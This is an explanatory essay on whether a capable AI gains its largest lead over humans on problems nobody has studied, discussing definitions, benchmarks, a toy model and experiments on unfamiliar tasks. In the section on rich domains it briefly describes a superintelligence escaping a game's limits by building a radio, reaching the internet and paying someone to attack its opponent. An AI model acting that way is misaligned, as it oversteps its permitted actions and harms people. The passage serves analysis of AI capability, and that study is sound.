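# Does a general AI gain most on problems humans have not studied, and how could that be tested?

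## What is an unstudied problem, and what is being claimed?

An unstudied problem is one on which humans have spent little or no effort, whether or not it is hard. One conjecture is that a capable enough artificial intelligence (AI) might beat people by its widest margin on such problems. People solve most hard problems with inherited help, such as textbooks, tools and their predecessors' failed attempts, and that help is missing when nobody has worked on a problem. But today's AI systems learn largely from what people have written, so they may instead be weakest on problems that nobody has written about. Neither view is easy to test, because most tests of AI compare its answers with human ones.

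### General intelligence, benchmarks and the human reference

The conjecture is about general AI. *General intelligence*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, defines the term as the capacity to learn a great many domains that nobody built in beforehand. For example, bees make hives and beavers make dams by instinct, but a person can study both and plan a dam with honeycomb bracing. The entry distinguishes this capacity from "human-level" ability, since a mind could be general and still weaker than a person's.

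In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concede that generality comes in degrees and has no mature formal theory. They propose judging a system by how much it learns rather than how much it knows. In their example, two people are new to a town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, and Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her own routes, but Beth copes better everywhere else and could even help plan the streets of another town. The conjecture about unstudied problems concerns systems like Beth, because a system that had only memorised human solutions would have nothing to draw on where no solutions exist.

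Definitions of general AI require different levels of capability. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and "artificial superintelligence" (ASI) for one that outperforms large collectives of experts in virtually every domain. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) questions whether humans are general at all and regards AGI as a flawed concept. This dispute matters little here, because the conjecture requires only a system that can take on problems nobody prepared it for.

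A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A human reference is a human answer, score or judgment that testers use to mark a system. Experts may supply the answer key, as with the medical datasets that Manheim describes in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, where a system scores well by matching the experts' judgment of each case. People may also supply the score to beat or determine which tasks belong in the test. For example, the ARC Prize, which runs puzzle contests for AI, tries its puzzles on people, and its representative in Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel* stressed that the average person can do them.

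### Five properties that are easy to confuse

A problem is unstudied if people have given it little or no attention, as measured by papers, attempts or hours. This differs from being unsolved, which means that nobody has found the answer. The Jacobian conjecture, a statement about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses, remained unsolved for decades while mathematicians worked on it. According to the blog Noahpinion, an AI model has now disproved it, 87 years after it first appeared. A logic puzzle that a computer generated a minute ago is unstudied, but it may take only five minutes to solve.

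The puzzle also shows that "prior attention" is ambiguous. Nobody has worked on this particular grid, but people have worked on grids of its type for years, and any solver can use their methods. Since the conjecture is about accumulated knowledge, attention to the type has to count. If an experimenter only changed the numbers in a textbook exercise, the problems would be new, but people could still use everything already known about solving that type of exercise.

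Whether a problem is unfamiliar depends on who is solving it. A street that Alice has never driven down is unfamiliar to her but routine for her neighbours. For an AI, the nearest equivalent is a problem unlike anything in its training data. The ARC puzzles are designed to be new to the machine and manageable for ordinary people. Success on them is evidence that a system can go beyond its training, but only weak evidence of how it would do on problems that are new to everybody.

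For complexity, the AI Alignment Forum's entry *rich domain* offers a usable definition. A domain is rich, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that its space of strategies is too large and irregular for people to search for the best ones, and that its known rules do not let people rule outcomes out with certainty. The entry sketches a spectrum that starts with tic-tac-toe as a pure system of rules, passes through chess and Go, and ends with the real world. The neighbouring entry *logical game* denies that chess is rich at all so long as the universe contains only the board and two players. That looks too strict for present purposes, and it is better to treat complexity as a matter of degree. It also depends on where one draws the problem's boundary. In a real room, as Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* points out, a chess player can also annoy, bribe or drug the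 opponent. (Arbital was an online encyclopaedia with many entries on AI alignment, a good part of them by Yudkowsky.)

A problem is checkable if someone who is given an answer can tell whether it is right. Some answers are much easier to check than to find. If someone publishes the hash of a long random string, anyone can check a proposed string by computing its hash, a short code that is infeasible to reverse if the hash function is secure. As *general intelligence* points out, no general reasoner that fits inside the physical universe could find the string. Checking can also be the harder part. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century. That person could see that a working machine cooled a house, but could not tell from the sketch that it would, because they would lack the physics that explains it.

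| Problem | Prior attention | Answer known? | Familiar to the solver? | Complex? | Checkable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Jacobian conjecture before its reported disproof | Very heavy | No | To specialists | Yes | Yes, by verifying a proof or counterexample |
| A freshly generated logic puzzle | None on the grid, much on the type | Not until someone solves it | The type is | No | Yes, at once |
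| A newcomer's drive to an address across town | Heavy | Yes | No | No | Yes, on arrival |
| The string behind a new hash | None on the string, much on hash functions | Only to its maker | No | Simple rules, vast search | Yes, at once |
| Tic-tac-toe as pure rules | Exhaustive | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The best strategy in a newly invented game as large as Go | None | No | To nobody | Yes | Partly: rival strategies can compete, but nobody can certify the best |

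The conjecture has most at stake in cases like the new game, which is unstudied, unsolved, complex and unfamiliar to man and machine alike.

### Lead and headroom

The AI's lead on a problem is *A* − *H*, where *A* is its performance and *H* is the best human performance. The headroom is *M* − *H*, where *M* is the best performance possible, measured on the same scale. Since *A* cannot exceed *M*, the lead cannot exceed the headroom, and an AI can have no lead where people already play perfectly. In tic-tac-toe, the standard example, a superintelligence would play optimally and still not win, as Yudkowsky notes in *Superintelligent*. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, adds everyday cases in which people already capture most of the available value, such as choosing lunch from a menu or writing down a phone number.

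Headroom can also be small because a task is too hard for anyone. Heninger and Johnson give weather as an example in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. Beyond about ten days, forecasts from atmospheric simulations are worse than guesses based on the local historical climate. Better measurement may extend this limit somewhat, but small uncertainties grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so each further day of useful forecasting requires far more precision than the day before.

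### The claim in two parts

The conjecture contains two claims, and one could be true without the other.

- The attention claim: among problems of equal complexity, the lead grows as prior attention falls.
- The complexity claim: among problems with equal prior attention, the lead grows as complexity rises.

The attention claim is true only if human performance falls further than the AI's on unstudied problems. A fall in human performance isn't enough, because an AI that learned from human work may do worse on these problems too. For example, suppose people score 80 and the AI scores 90 on a well-studied problem, and people drop to 40 on an unstudied problem of the same complexity. The claim holds if the AI drops to 70, since its lead grows from 10 points to 30, but not if it drops to 45, which cuts its lead to 5.

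Go shows why the two claims need separate tests. People had studied the game for more than two thousand years when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the strongest professionals. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* quotes a player as saying that humans had thought themselves one or two stones short of perfect play and now guessed three or four. AlphaGo's clear lead on such a complex and heavily studied problem fits the complexity claim but has no bearing on the attention claim. Testing the attention claim would require comparing Go with an equally large game that nobody had played. Outside games, complexity and prior attention are hard to separate, because people neglect some problems as trivial and others as hopeless.

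Saying that the AI's lead "grows" also assumes a common scale, and AI capability has no agreed unit. Nobody can say whether a lead of three stones at Go is larger than a lead of twenty percentage points on a chemistry test. Dividing the lead by the largest lead possible makes it easier to compare across problems, but it can reverse the ranking. If people score 90 out of 100 and the AI scores 99, the lead is 9 points, which is 90% of the largest possible lead. If people score 20 and the AI scores 50, the lead is 30 points, which is less than 40% of the largest possible lead. Any test of the claim has to fix its scale in advance.

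### Which humans, with what, for how long

The size of an AI's lead over people depends as much on which people it is compared with as on the AI. In *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares reserve "superhuman" for AI that is clearly better overall than the smartest individuals, and "superintelligent" for AI that even groups of people cannot compete with. The ASI that Genewein and colleagues describe would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and learning available in 2010. They set a cut-off date because tools and education keep raising what people can do. Without one, people could in principle match any superintelligence by building another and giving it the problem.

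Under that bar, an unstudied problem would not stay unstudied, because ten years of work by an entire research field is study. The humans would start with nothing and finish with a literature, so whatever part of the AI's lead came from missing knowledge would shrink along the way. A single expert with one afternoon has little time to build up that knowledge. The attention claim is therefore much easier to satisfy against individuals under a short time limit, and a large lead found there might not hold against a whole field.

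Resources also affect the comparison. People and computers can both get a sum right, but according to Arbital, the computer could be billions of times faster. An AI that uses a great deal of computing power might do better than people when both have the same amount of time, but worse when both have the same budget.

Even the choice of human sample can nearly double the apparent gap. OpenAI's model o3, announced in December 2024 and since overtaken, scored 87.5% on the ARC-AGI puzzles. In the LessWrong discussion *superhuman isn't well specified*, one participant compared this with a little over 75% for the average paid online worker. Another replied that this figure seemed to come from the training puzzles, and that the average on the evaluation puzzles was closer to 64%. The gap is about 12 points with the first figure and more than 23 with the second. Neither gap is a lead as defined above,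 because the average online worker is not the best human.

### Where the claim comes from, and why it matters

No named author seems to have stated the claim in this two-part form, which combines related arguments about where intelligence gives an advantage. Arbital comes closest, with a scale that counts an AI as "strongly superhuman" in a domain where the ceiling is far above human performance, or one so rich that people do not understand its key generalisations. Yudkowsky tentatively suggests that richer domains leave more room for strategies people cannot foresee. This is close to the complexity claim, but he also notes that an AI can be unpredictable while being less competent than a person, so surprising people does not by itself show that an AI is better than them. Neither argument explicitly involves prior attention. The attention claim is less developed, and it rests on the further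 idea that the things people fail to understand are often things they have not yet studied.

The claim affects how people should read test results. Manheim points out that in 1970 grandmasters could have ranked chess programs quite accurately by grading their moves, and that this method would have worked for decades. By the late 1990s it would have begun to fail, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won. Chess programs can be ranked by playing one another instead, but many benchmarks have no such alternative, and some of their designers want human ability built into the test. *AGITB* (2025), a proposal for an AGI benchmark, requires tasks that people can solve intuitively and current machine-learning models cannot. Under one of the ARC Prize's working definitions, AGI arrives when nobody can find any more problems that people can do and AI cannot. Tests of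 this kind are good for finding where machines still fall short of people. But if the claim holds, they draw their problems from the region where an AI's lead is smallest, so their scores will understate what the system can do on problems that people have not yet worked out.

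## Why would an AI's lead be largest where humans have studied least?

The attention claim, that an AI's lead grows as prior attention falls, assumes that people can reuse the methods earlier study produced. Solving a hard problem usually means trying many approaches that fail, but after others have studied it, the next person can start from a method that works. With enough inherited methods, someone of ordinary ability can come close to the best possible performance, so a more able solver can do only slightly better. Without them, the result depends on how well each solver can search unaided, and a more capable AI would have a larger lead.

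### What a known trick is worth

The software engineer Steve Newman discusses a classic puzzle in *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay on AI that is modestly more capable than people. Two cyclists start 20 miles apart and ride towards each other at 10 miles per hour each. A fly shuttles between their front wheels at 15 miles per hour until they meet. How far does it fly? The slow method is to add up the fly's trips. The first is 12 miles and each later trip is a fifth as long as the one before, so the total is 12 × (1 + 1/5 + 1/25 + …) = 15 miles. It is quicker to notice that the cyclists meet after an hour, so the fly covers 15 miles.

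In a well-known story, the mathematician John von Neumann instantly answered a puzzle that can be solved either with a trick or by summing a series. When the questioner supposed that he had heard the trick before, he replied that he had simply summed the series. Anyone who knows the trick can answer about as fast, so his extra ability gains him almost nothing over them on this puzzle. He would be far ahead of people who knew neither the trick nor the formula for the series.

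Newman argues more broadly that superintelligent AI might have its greatest impact on problems that are complex, difficult and novel, such as those at the frontier of science and engineering. Complex projects break down into layers of subtasks, and skill affects both the plan and each step. A programmer whose plan has twice as many steps, and who takes twice as long over each, needs four times as long overall. On a difficult task, a weaker worker may find no solution while a stronger one finds several and picks the best. On a novel task, nobody can fall back on experience or copy what others have done.

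Novelty is the only one of these three properties that concerns how much people have already studied a problem. Small differences in skill would compound just as much on a complex problem that people had studied for centuries. The research frontier is also a poor example of a neglected area, since many people may be working on the same open question.

Newman's remark about chess is better evidence for the value of study. Computers that analyse the opening at great length mostly choose openings that people have played for decades. Players can memorise what others have worked out about the opening, whereas later positions are often new to both sides. Human play seems to come close to the computer's where people have had time to build on each other's work. The comparison is imperfect, because several openings may be about equally good, which would make the opening hard to get wrong.

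### A toy model

A small model makes the argument easier to examine. It comes from no source, and its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose that a solver's score on a problem is

score = 1 − exp(−(s + x)/c)

where *s* is inherited knowledge, *x* is the solver's own effective effort and *c* is the problem's complexity. The score starts at 0 and approaches 1, which is perfect performance, with diminishing returns. Effective effort combines ability and time, so a better thinker gets more out of the same afternoon. The human has *x* = 1 and the AI has *x* = 3.

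| Complexity (*c*) | Human and AI scores, unstudied (*s* = 0) | Lead | Human and AI scores, studied (*s* = 2) | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.98 and 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 and 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.63 and 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.95 and 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.22 and 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.53 and 0.71 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.05 and 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.14 and 0.22 | 0.08 |

The AI is two units of effort ahead in every row, but the lead those units produce depends on how much humans have already studied the problem. The lead is exp(−s/c) × (exp(−1/c) − exp(−3/c)). Raising *s* shrinks the first factor and leaves the second unchanged, so more study of a given problem always means a smaller lead. The size of the reduction depends on the problem's complexity, *c*. Two units of inherited knowledge cut the lead by 86% when *c* = 1 but by only about 10% when *c* = 20, because that much knowledge brings anyone only slightly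 closer to solving a very hard problem.

The toy model gives less support to the claim about complexity. On unstudied problems, the lead rises from 0.02 at *c* = 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 at about *c* = 1.8, then falls to 0.09 at *c* = 20. Both solvers do well on the easiest problems, which leaves little room for a lead, and both do badly on the hardest. The weather forecasts that Heninger and Johnson discuss are different because the best possible score is low for any solver. In the toy model a perfect score is always possible, but on the hardest problems neither solver has put in enough effort to get near it. A more capable AI would therefore have its largest lead on more complex problems. If its effort rises from 3 to 30, the peak moves to about *c* = 8.5.

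The model that gives a strong AI its largest lead on unstudied problems also gives a weak AI its largest deficit there. If the AI is less able than the human, with *x* = 0.5, then at *c* = 1 it trails by 0.24 on the unstudied problem and by only 0.03 on the studied one. This happens because inherited knowledge narrows the gap between two solvers, whichever of them is ahead. Newman reaches a similar view without a formula, suggesting that complex, novel tasks may be the last that AI becomes able to do, and the ones on which it has the largest impact once it can.

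The choice of scale matters even more. The human's headroom, which is the distance between the human score and a perfect score, is exp(−(s + 1)/c). Dividing the lead by this headroom gives 1 − exp(−2/c), which doesn't depend on *s*, so prior attention makes no difference on this scale. The AI closes 86% of the headroom when *c* = 1, and this share falls steadily as complexity rises. Two people could therefore look at the same results and disagree about whether the attention claim is true, if one cares about raw scores and the other cares about the share of remaining errors removed.

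The model depends on two assumptions, that both solvers make equally good use of what they inherit and that the AI's own effort stays at 3 when there is no literature to learn from. The second is more doubtful, given how much today's systems learn from human work.

### What heavy study does to a price

In markets, attention removes gains because traders who profit from a piece of knowledge use up the profit in it. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an uncle who buys Nintendo shares because he liked playing Super Mario Bros. The people selling him the shares have heard of the game too, so the price already reflects it. If nobody in finance had heard of the game and the shares cost a dollar, the first hedge fund to find out would rush to buy, pushing the price up. Because of such trading, very few people can predict tomorrow's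 price of a heavily traded share better than the market does.

The example also shows how study raises the human performance an AI has to beat. The best human estimate of a heavily traded share's value is its price, which pools what thousands of people know, while the best human answer to a question nobody has studied may be one person's guess. The exception that Yudkowsky and Soares allow also fits this pattern. Some of their friends made good money by predicting the effect of the COVID lockdowns on the stock market before anyone else did, when the situation was new and prices had not yet adjusted.

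Yudkowsky and Soares define efficiency relative to a particular observer. Alice is "epistemically efficient" relative to Bob in some domain if Bob cannot predict any of the ways in which her estimates are wrong. In their example, technologically advanced aliens estimate the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. The estimate would be wrong, but people could not tell whether it was too high or too low. The same idea applies to moves in a game. Most players cannot find better moves than those of Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, but the program Stockfish can.

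By the same reasoning, a price that no person can improve on may still contain errors that a better predictor would find. Heavy trading removes the gains that traders can see, but it leaves little for an AI only if the traders are also close to the limit of what can be predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares use the market as an example of something smarter than any individual, and they do not claim that studying a subject generally exhausts it.

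Markets are also unusual in paying people to correct other people's mistakes. A trader who spots a mispriced share earns money by trading until the price is right, while a doctor or an engineer who spots a flaw in a standard method may earn nothing by fixing it. So outside markets, people could study a subject for decades and still leave large improvements unmade because nobody had a reason to make them.

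### How rich domains leave room

Even if study brings people closer to the best possible performance, we still need to show that they start far below it. Arbital's concept of a rich domain is meant to explain why they might. Such a domain has too many strategies to search, and its known rules exclude too little. Tic-tac-toe leaves a superintelligence no such room to outperform people, but Yudkowsky adds that this holds only if the machine can do nothing except play moves in the game. It would have many more options than the nine squares if it could turn its circuits into a radio, reach the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

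Arbital generalises from such cases to the claim that almost all real-world domains are rich, or may be for all anyone knows, because most real things are entangled with many others. To make the vague "almost all" and "may be" more precise, it also says people should assign a probability of at least one in three that a superintelligence could find strategies they cannot foresee, unless its options are about as narrow as those of a machine that only reports what is provable in standard set theory. Arbital stipulates this figure, which is modest for a claim about almost all domains.

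Richness mainly supports the complexity claim, because it depends on how large and irregular the space of strategies is. A domain can stay rich through centuries of study, as Go did. But the word "known" makes richness depend on prior study too. As people discover how a domain works, they can rule out more outcomes, and the domain becomes less rich for them. So if two domains are equally complex, the unstudied one is probably richer, but the concept gives no way to estimate how much richer.

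Yudkowsky uses a separate term, strong cognitive uncontainability, for an agent that wins by using facts people do not have. His example is a sketch of an air conditioner, which would mean nothing to someone in the eleventh century. This seems to directly support the attention claim, because nobody had yet worked out the relevant physics.

But the air conditioner came from centuries of study. In the example, the people who inherited that knowledge have the advantage over those who didn't. On a problem that nobody has studied, neither the AI nor humans start with such knowledge. To gain a similar advantage, the AI would first have to do the missing study itself, including any experiments it required. The example shows how much missing knowledge can matter, but not whether an AI could supply it quickly.

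### Experts without practice

Research on human expertise explains in more detail what people lose when a problem is new. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews this research and describes expertise as a stock of mental representations, which are learned patterns that let an expert recognise a situation, know what to expect and see what to do. People build them by practising and getting feedback on the results.

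One of Sotala's examples comes from the psychologist Gary Klein. A fire lieutenant was fighting what seemed to be an ordinary kitchen fire, but the water had little effect, and the room was hotter and quieter than it should have been. He ordered his crew out just before the floor collapsed. The fire was in a basement he didn't know existed. He knew from his experience of typical fires that something was wrong, but not what it was. To work that out, he would have had to mentally simulate how the fire had developed, which is how experts deal with unfamiliar situations.

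According to Klein, people's mental simulations tend to be limited to about three causal factors and six steps. Sotala argues that an AI with a larger working memory could run much bigger simulations, since ordinary computer models already handle thousands of variables. Experts don't need large simulations for familiar problems because they can rely on learned patterns. Nobody has those patterns for an unstudied problem, so people have to rely on small simulations, and Sotala expects AI to have room to improve on these. This is one of the better arguments for the attention claim because it identifies what people lose on an unstudied problem and why an AI might lose less.

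It is less clear how much a bigger simulation would help. Klein describes a professor who used inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the move from socialism to a market economy. His main error was failing to foresee that the government would close unproductive plants more cautiously than it had promised. Sotala takes this as a sign that adding a variable or two can improve predictions considerably. It could equally mean that three well-chosen factors capture most of what anyone can predict. In the abstract of his first version, written in 2016, Sotala suggested that AI might even master domains that are currently too hard for humans. He dropped that suggestion from the later abstract and kept only the claim that AI could improve substantially on human intelligence.

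Forecasting tournaments provide some evidence of how well people do without specialist knowledge. In the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, volunteers estimated the probability of events such as a North Korean missile launch before a given date. The best, known as superforecasters, had no particular expertise in most of the questions. On an error scale from 0 to 2, where random guessing scores 0.5, they scored 0.25 at the end of the first year, against 0.37 for the other participants. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than the others' forecasts 100 days ahead. A newspaper also reported that they beat intelligence analysts who could read classified data, but Sotala warns that this claim came from an unnamed participant and that no official figures exist.

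These results suggest that general reasoning ability helps a lot when a question is new, but they do not show what happens when the underlying subject is new as well. Nearly everything needed to answer an unstudied question can already be well known. For example, one superforecaster had to judge whether tests on the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat would find polonium. Nobody had studied that question before, but he began by reading about how polonium testing works. Sotala proposes that an AI could follow the same procedure while pursuing many lines of inquiry in parallel. The AI would also be drawing on existing disciplines.

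Sotala's review also casts doubt on using prior attention to measure what people know. It reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters, livestock judges, physicists and chess masters are among the experts who perform well, and clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers and intelligence analysts are among those who perform badly. Neglect can't explain the difference, since people have been judging court cases for a very long time. Shanteau attributes it largely to feedback. A weather forecaster repeats the same task and soon learns whether the forecast was right, while an intelligence analyst faces a different case each time and may never find out.

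In the toy model, human attention raises *s* only where people get feedback they can learn from. Court judgments would then resemble an unstudied problem, even though people have spent many hours on them. An AI would not necessarily do better there, because it also needs feedback to learn. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein add that a domain must have stable regularities before anyone can develop skill in it. They say the future value of individual stocks has almost none, so share prices may be hard to beat as much because of chance as because people have studied them.

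### Tasks that evolution never prepared people for

The remaining argument, from Goldfeder, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and their colleagues, is that evolution made people specialists in surviving in the physical world. They argue that people feel their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. On this view, the chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, because it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. An AI could therefore be most valuable on tasks that people do badly or cannot do at all.

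Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They hold that a human brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The disagreement matters less for the attention claim than it seems to, because on an unstudied problem people have not yet spent the time or gathered the data that Hassabis's argument requires.

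Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system that spreads finite resources over more tasks has less for each. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no single learning method works best on every problem. In their example, the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. If they are right, the largest leads would go to specialised systems rather than to a general AI, and somebody would have to decide that a neglected problem was worth specialising in. But they also want systems to specialise quickly, and propose measuring intelligence by how fast a system learns new tasks. That ability would be useful on a problem that no system could have prepared for.

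In *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, an essay from February 2025, Newman compares chess with multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers. The multiplication takes a few million simple operations. A person would need weeks and would almost certainly make mistakes, while a cheap smartphone can do more of these multiplications in a second than a person could in a lifetime. Computers also beat people at chess, but by a much smaller margin, because chess involves strategic patterns that the brain handles fairly well. In his earlier essay, Newman wondered whether the machine's advantage generally shrinks as problems become more open-ended and complex, which would be the reverse of the complexity claim. He did not settle whether this pattern was permanent or temporary.

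Machines have an enormous lead over humans in multiplication, even though every school teaches it and the method is short enough to write on a card. The task suits machines but not the human brain. How well a task fits human abilities is therefore a third influence on the lead, along with how much humans have studied the task and how complex it is. Researchers who ignored this influence could wrongly attribute its effect to one of the other two.

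Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, makes a related argument about Moravec's paradox, the observation that reasoning is easier for computers than perception and movement, while the opposite is true for people. Evolution has had the longest time and the strongest pressure to improve perception and movement. General reasoning, which sets people apart from chimpanzees, is too recent for evolution to have improved it much. Epoch AI therefore expects AI to take over tasks sooner if evolution has optimised people less for them. Newman applies the same reasoning to science. Because evolution did not select for running research programmes or finding the principle behind a set of data, he sees no evidence that people are near the limit of how well either can be done.

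This argument could support the attention claim indirectly. People tend to give up on problems where they make no progress, so the problems human brains are worst suited to may also be the least studied. The AI's lead would then be large on neglected problems, but not because of the neglect. Other tasks, though, may be little studied because people never needed to study them. People can cross a cluttered room or read a stranger's mood without consulting any research, because humans evolved these skills. Counting papers or hours of study could group these tasks with problems people abandoned as hopeless, although an AI's lead would probably be smallest on the evolved skills and might be largest on the abandoned problems.

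## What could shrink or reverse that lead?

In the toy model, the AI brings three units of effort to a problem whether or not anyone has studied it. That assumption is doubtful for systems that learn from human work. Even an AI that needs no human help faces other limits. Some outcomes are unpredictable, trained people may already be close to the best possible performance on some tasks, and progress in a new field may depend on slow experiments.

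### Skill that comes from the human record

In 2019 François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC puzzles, distinguished a system's skill from how efficiently it acquires skill, much as Yudkowsky and Soares separate what a system knows from how much it learns. If two systems are equally skilled, the one that needed less training is likely to do better on a task that is new to both. A language model is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its high scores on familiar tasks are weak evidence of how it would do on an unstudied problem.

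Researchers can look for this weakness by altering a familiar task and measuring how far the score falls. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five AI models the same 80 programming problems in Python, in JavaScript and in five deliberately awkward "esoteric" languages, such as Whitespace, which uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks. These languages can in principle express any algorithm that Python can, but examples of code written in them are scarce. The code-sharing site GitHub had 684,596 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare, whose programs look like plays.

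The best models solved every problem in Python, but no model solved more than 11.2% of the problems in any of the esoteric languages, even with documentation and up to five rounds of correction. Three worked examples raised the average score by only 0.8 percentage points. In the rarest languages, most programs failed before they could run, while in Brainfuck the models often wrote valid code that did the wrong thing. But these languages are hard by design, and a good human programmer would struggle with them too.

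Smaller changes usually cause smaller drops. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real names in documents with invented ones and asked questions that the documents answered. Where the replacement changed the right answer, every model did worse, with significant drops of roughly 4% to 16% depending on the type of question. Changing the rules can lower accuracy more. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a small model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when the problems included rules that contradicted what it had learned. *MatheMagic* (2025) found that even the strongest models it tested sometimes used ordinary arithmetic when the task had redefined it.

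Some of these failures may come from habit, as when a British driver in France drifts to the wrong side of the road. An unstudied problem may not trigger such a habit. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) gave new logical operators new names, which avoided misleading associations, and models that could generate enough text handled them as accurately as familiar ones. Tests that contradict a rule the model knows well may therefore exaggerate how badly it would do on a truly new problem. But all these tests leave most of the familiar task in place, which a truly new problem might not.

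Chess allows a more gradual comparison. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tested language models on three groups of 500 positions. The familiar positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The less familiar ones came from playing random moves from the start of a game, and the least familiar from placing pieces on the board at random. The researchers scored each move by how many hundredths of a pawn worse it was than the best move, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000.

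With a moderate amount of reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 lost an average of 12 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) per move in the familiar positions and 299 in the scattered ones. The larger loss is like giving away a knight or bishop every move. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, at its lowest reasoning setting, made illegal moves in 0.2% of the familiar positions and 51.6% of the scattered ones. The scattered positions may simply be harder, but that does not easily explain the illegal moves, since the rules were the same. Pleiss and colleagues say human players do not seem to break the rules more often in strange positions.

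Suppose that the AI's effort in the toy model falls from 3 to 0.5 when it inherits nothing. At *c* = 1, it then leads people by 0.04 on the studied problem but trails them by 0.24 on the unstudied one. The attention claim still holds if the AI's effort on the unstudied problem stays above about 1.12, a loss of more than 60%, because its lead is then larger there than on the studied problem. Pleiss and colleagues had no human baseline, and Sharma and Chopra compared the models' scores with their own scores in Python, so neither experiment shows whether people's scores would fall further than the models' did.

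### Whether AI can do without the record

One reply is that an AI can learn from experience it generates itself. Pleiss and colleagues gave the same positions to Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. It made no illegal moves, and its average loss ranged from 4 on its best group of positions to 54 on its worst. If the scattered positions were its worst group, its advantage over GPT-5 grew from about 8 on the familiar positions to about 245 on the scattered ones. The attention claim predicts this pattern, if GPT-5 stands in for people who rely on inherited knowledge. But the engine's losses also rose nearly fourteenfold, so strange positions are probably harder for any player.

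Self-play is much harder to apply outside games. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess in a few hours. Cars also improved through repeated practice, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. An AI could practise a newly invented board game millions of times without help, but to practise treating a new disease that way, it would need somebody to have already built an accurate simulation of the disease.

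Newer models may also depend less on familiar material, but the evidence is mixed. With little or no reasoning, GPT-5's average loss was 70% lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-4o, on the familiar chess positions, but only 6% lower on the scattered ones. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer cut its loss on the scattered positions by 65% and its loss on the familiar positions by 77%, so the ratio of the first loss to the second grew.

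Scores in the esoteric languages rose quickly once the systems had better tools. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra tested six coding agents, AI systems that can edit files and run programs, on four of the five languages. Vaughan (2026) reports that the agents' scores differed by as much as 88.4 percentage points, so the best must have scored at least 88.4%. The same agents were within 6.6 points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, which uses ordinary programming languages. The two experiments on esoteric languages gave their systems different tools, so better models alone do not explain the improvement.

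*Frontier Agents and Metaprogramming* (2026), another of Vaughan's posts, explains that the agents also found a way to keep using what they knew, by writing Python programs that produced the esoteric code. Human experts do something similar when they turn a new problem into one they can already solve. This lets an AI use the human record on a problem that the record does not cover, but only if it can find a suitable translation.

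Evidence about the limits of AI models can also go out of date quickly. Pleiss and colleagues cite scores below 1% from the March 2026 release of ARC-AGI-3, which tests models in invented environments. By September, the ARC Prize had scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7% in its standard set-up.

### Outcomes that nobody can predict

Even an AI that could learn everything for itself could not predict some outcomes. A standard example shows how fast errors grow in a chaotic system such as the weather. Each step doubles a number between 0 and 1, then subtracts 1 if the result is 1 or more. Starting from 0.2, this gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and so on. If a forecaster measures the starting number as 0.2001, the error doubles at each step, and after 12 steps the forecast is about 0.61 when the true value is 0.2.

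| Steps | True value | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2001 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2016 | 0.0016 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.2256 | 0.0256 |
| 12 | 0.2 | 0.6096 | 0.4096 |

The forecaster knows the rule perfectly and applies it without mistakes, but the forecast is useless after twelve steps. Any error in the starting number doubles at each step until it is about as large as the whole range. Measuring that number a thousand times more precisely would add only ten steps, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and measuring it a million times more precisely would add only twenty.

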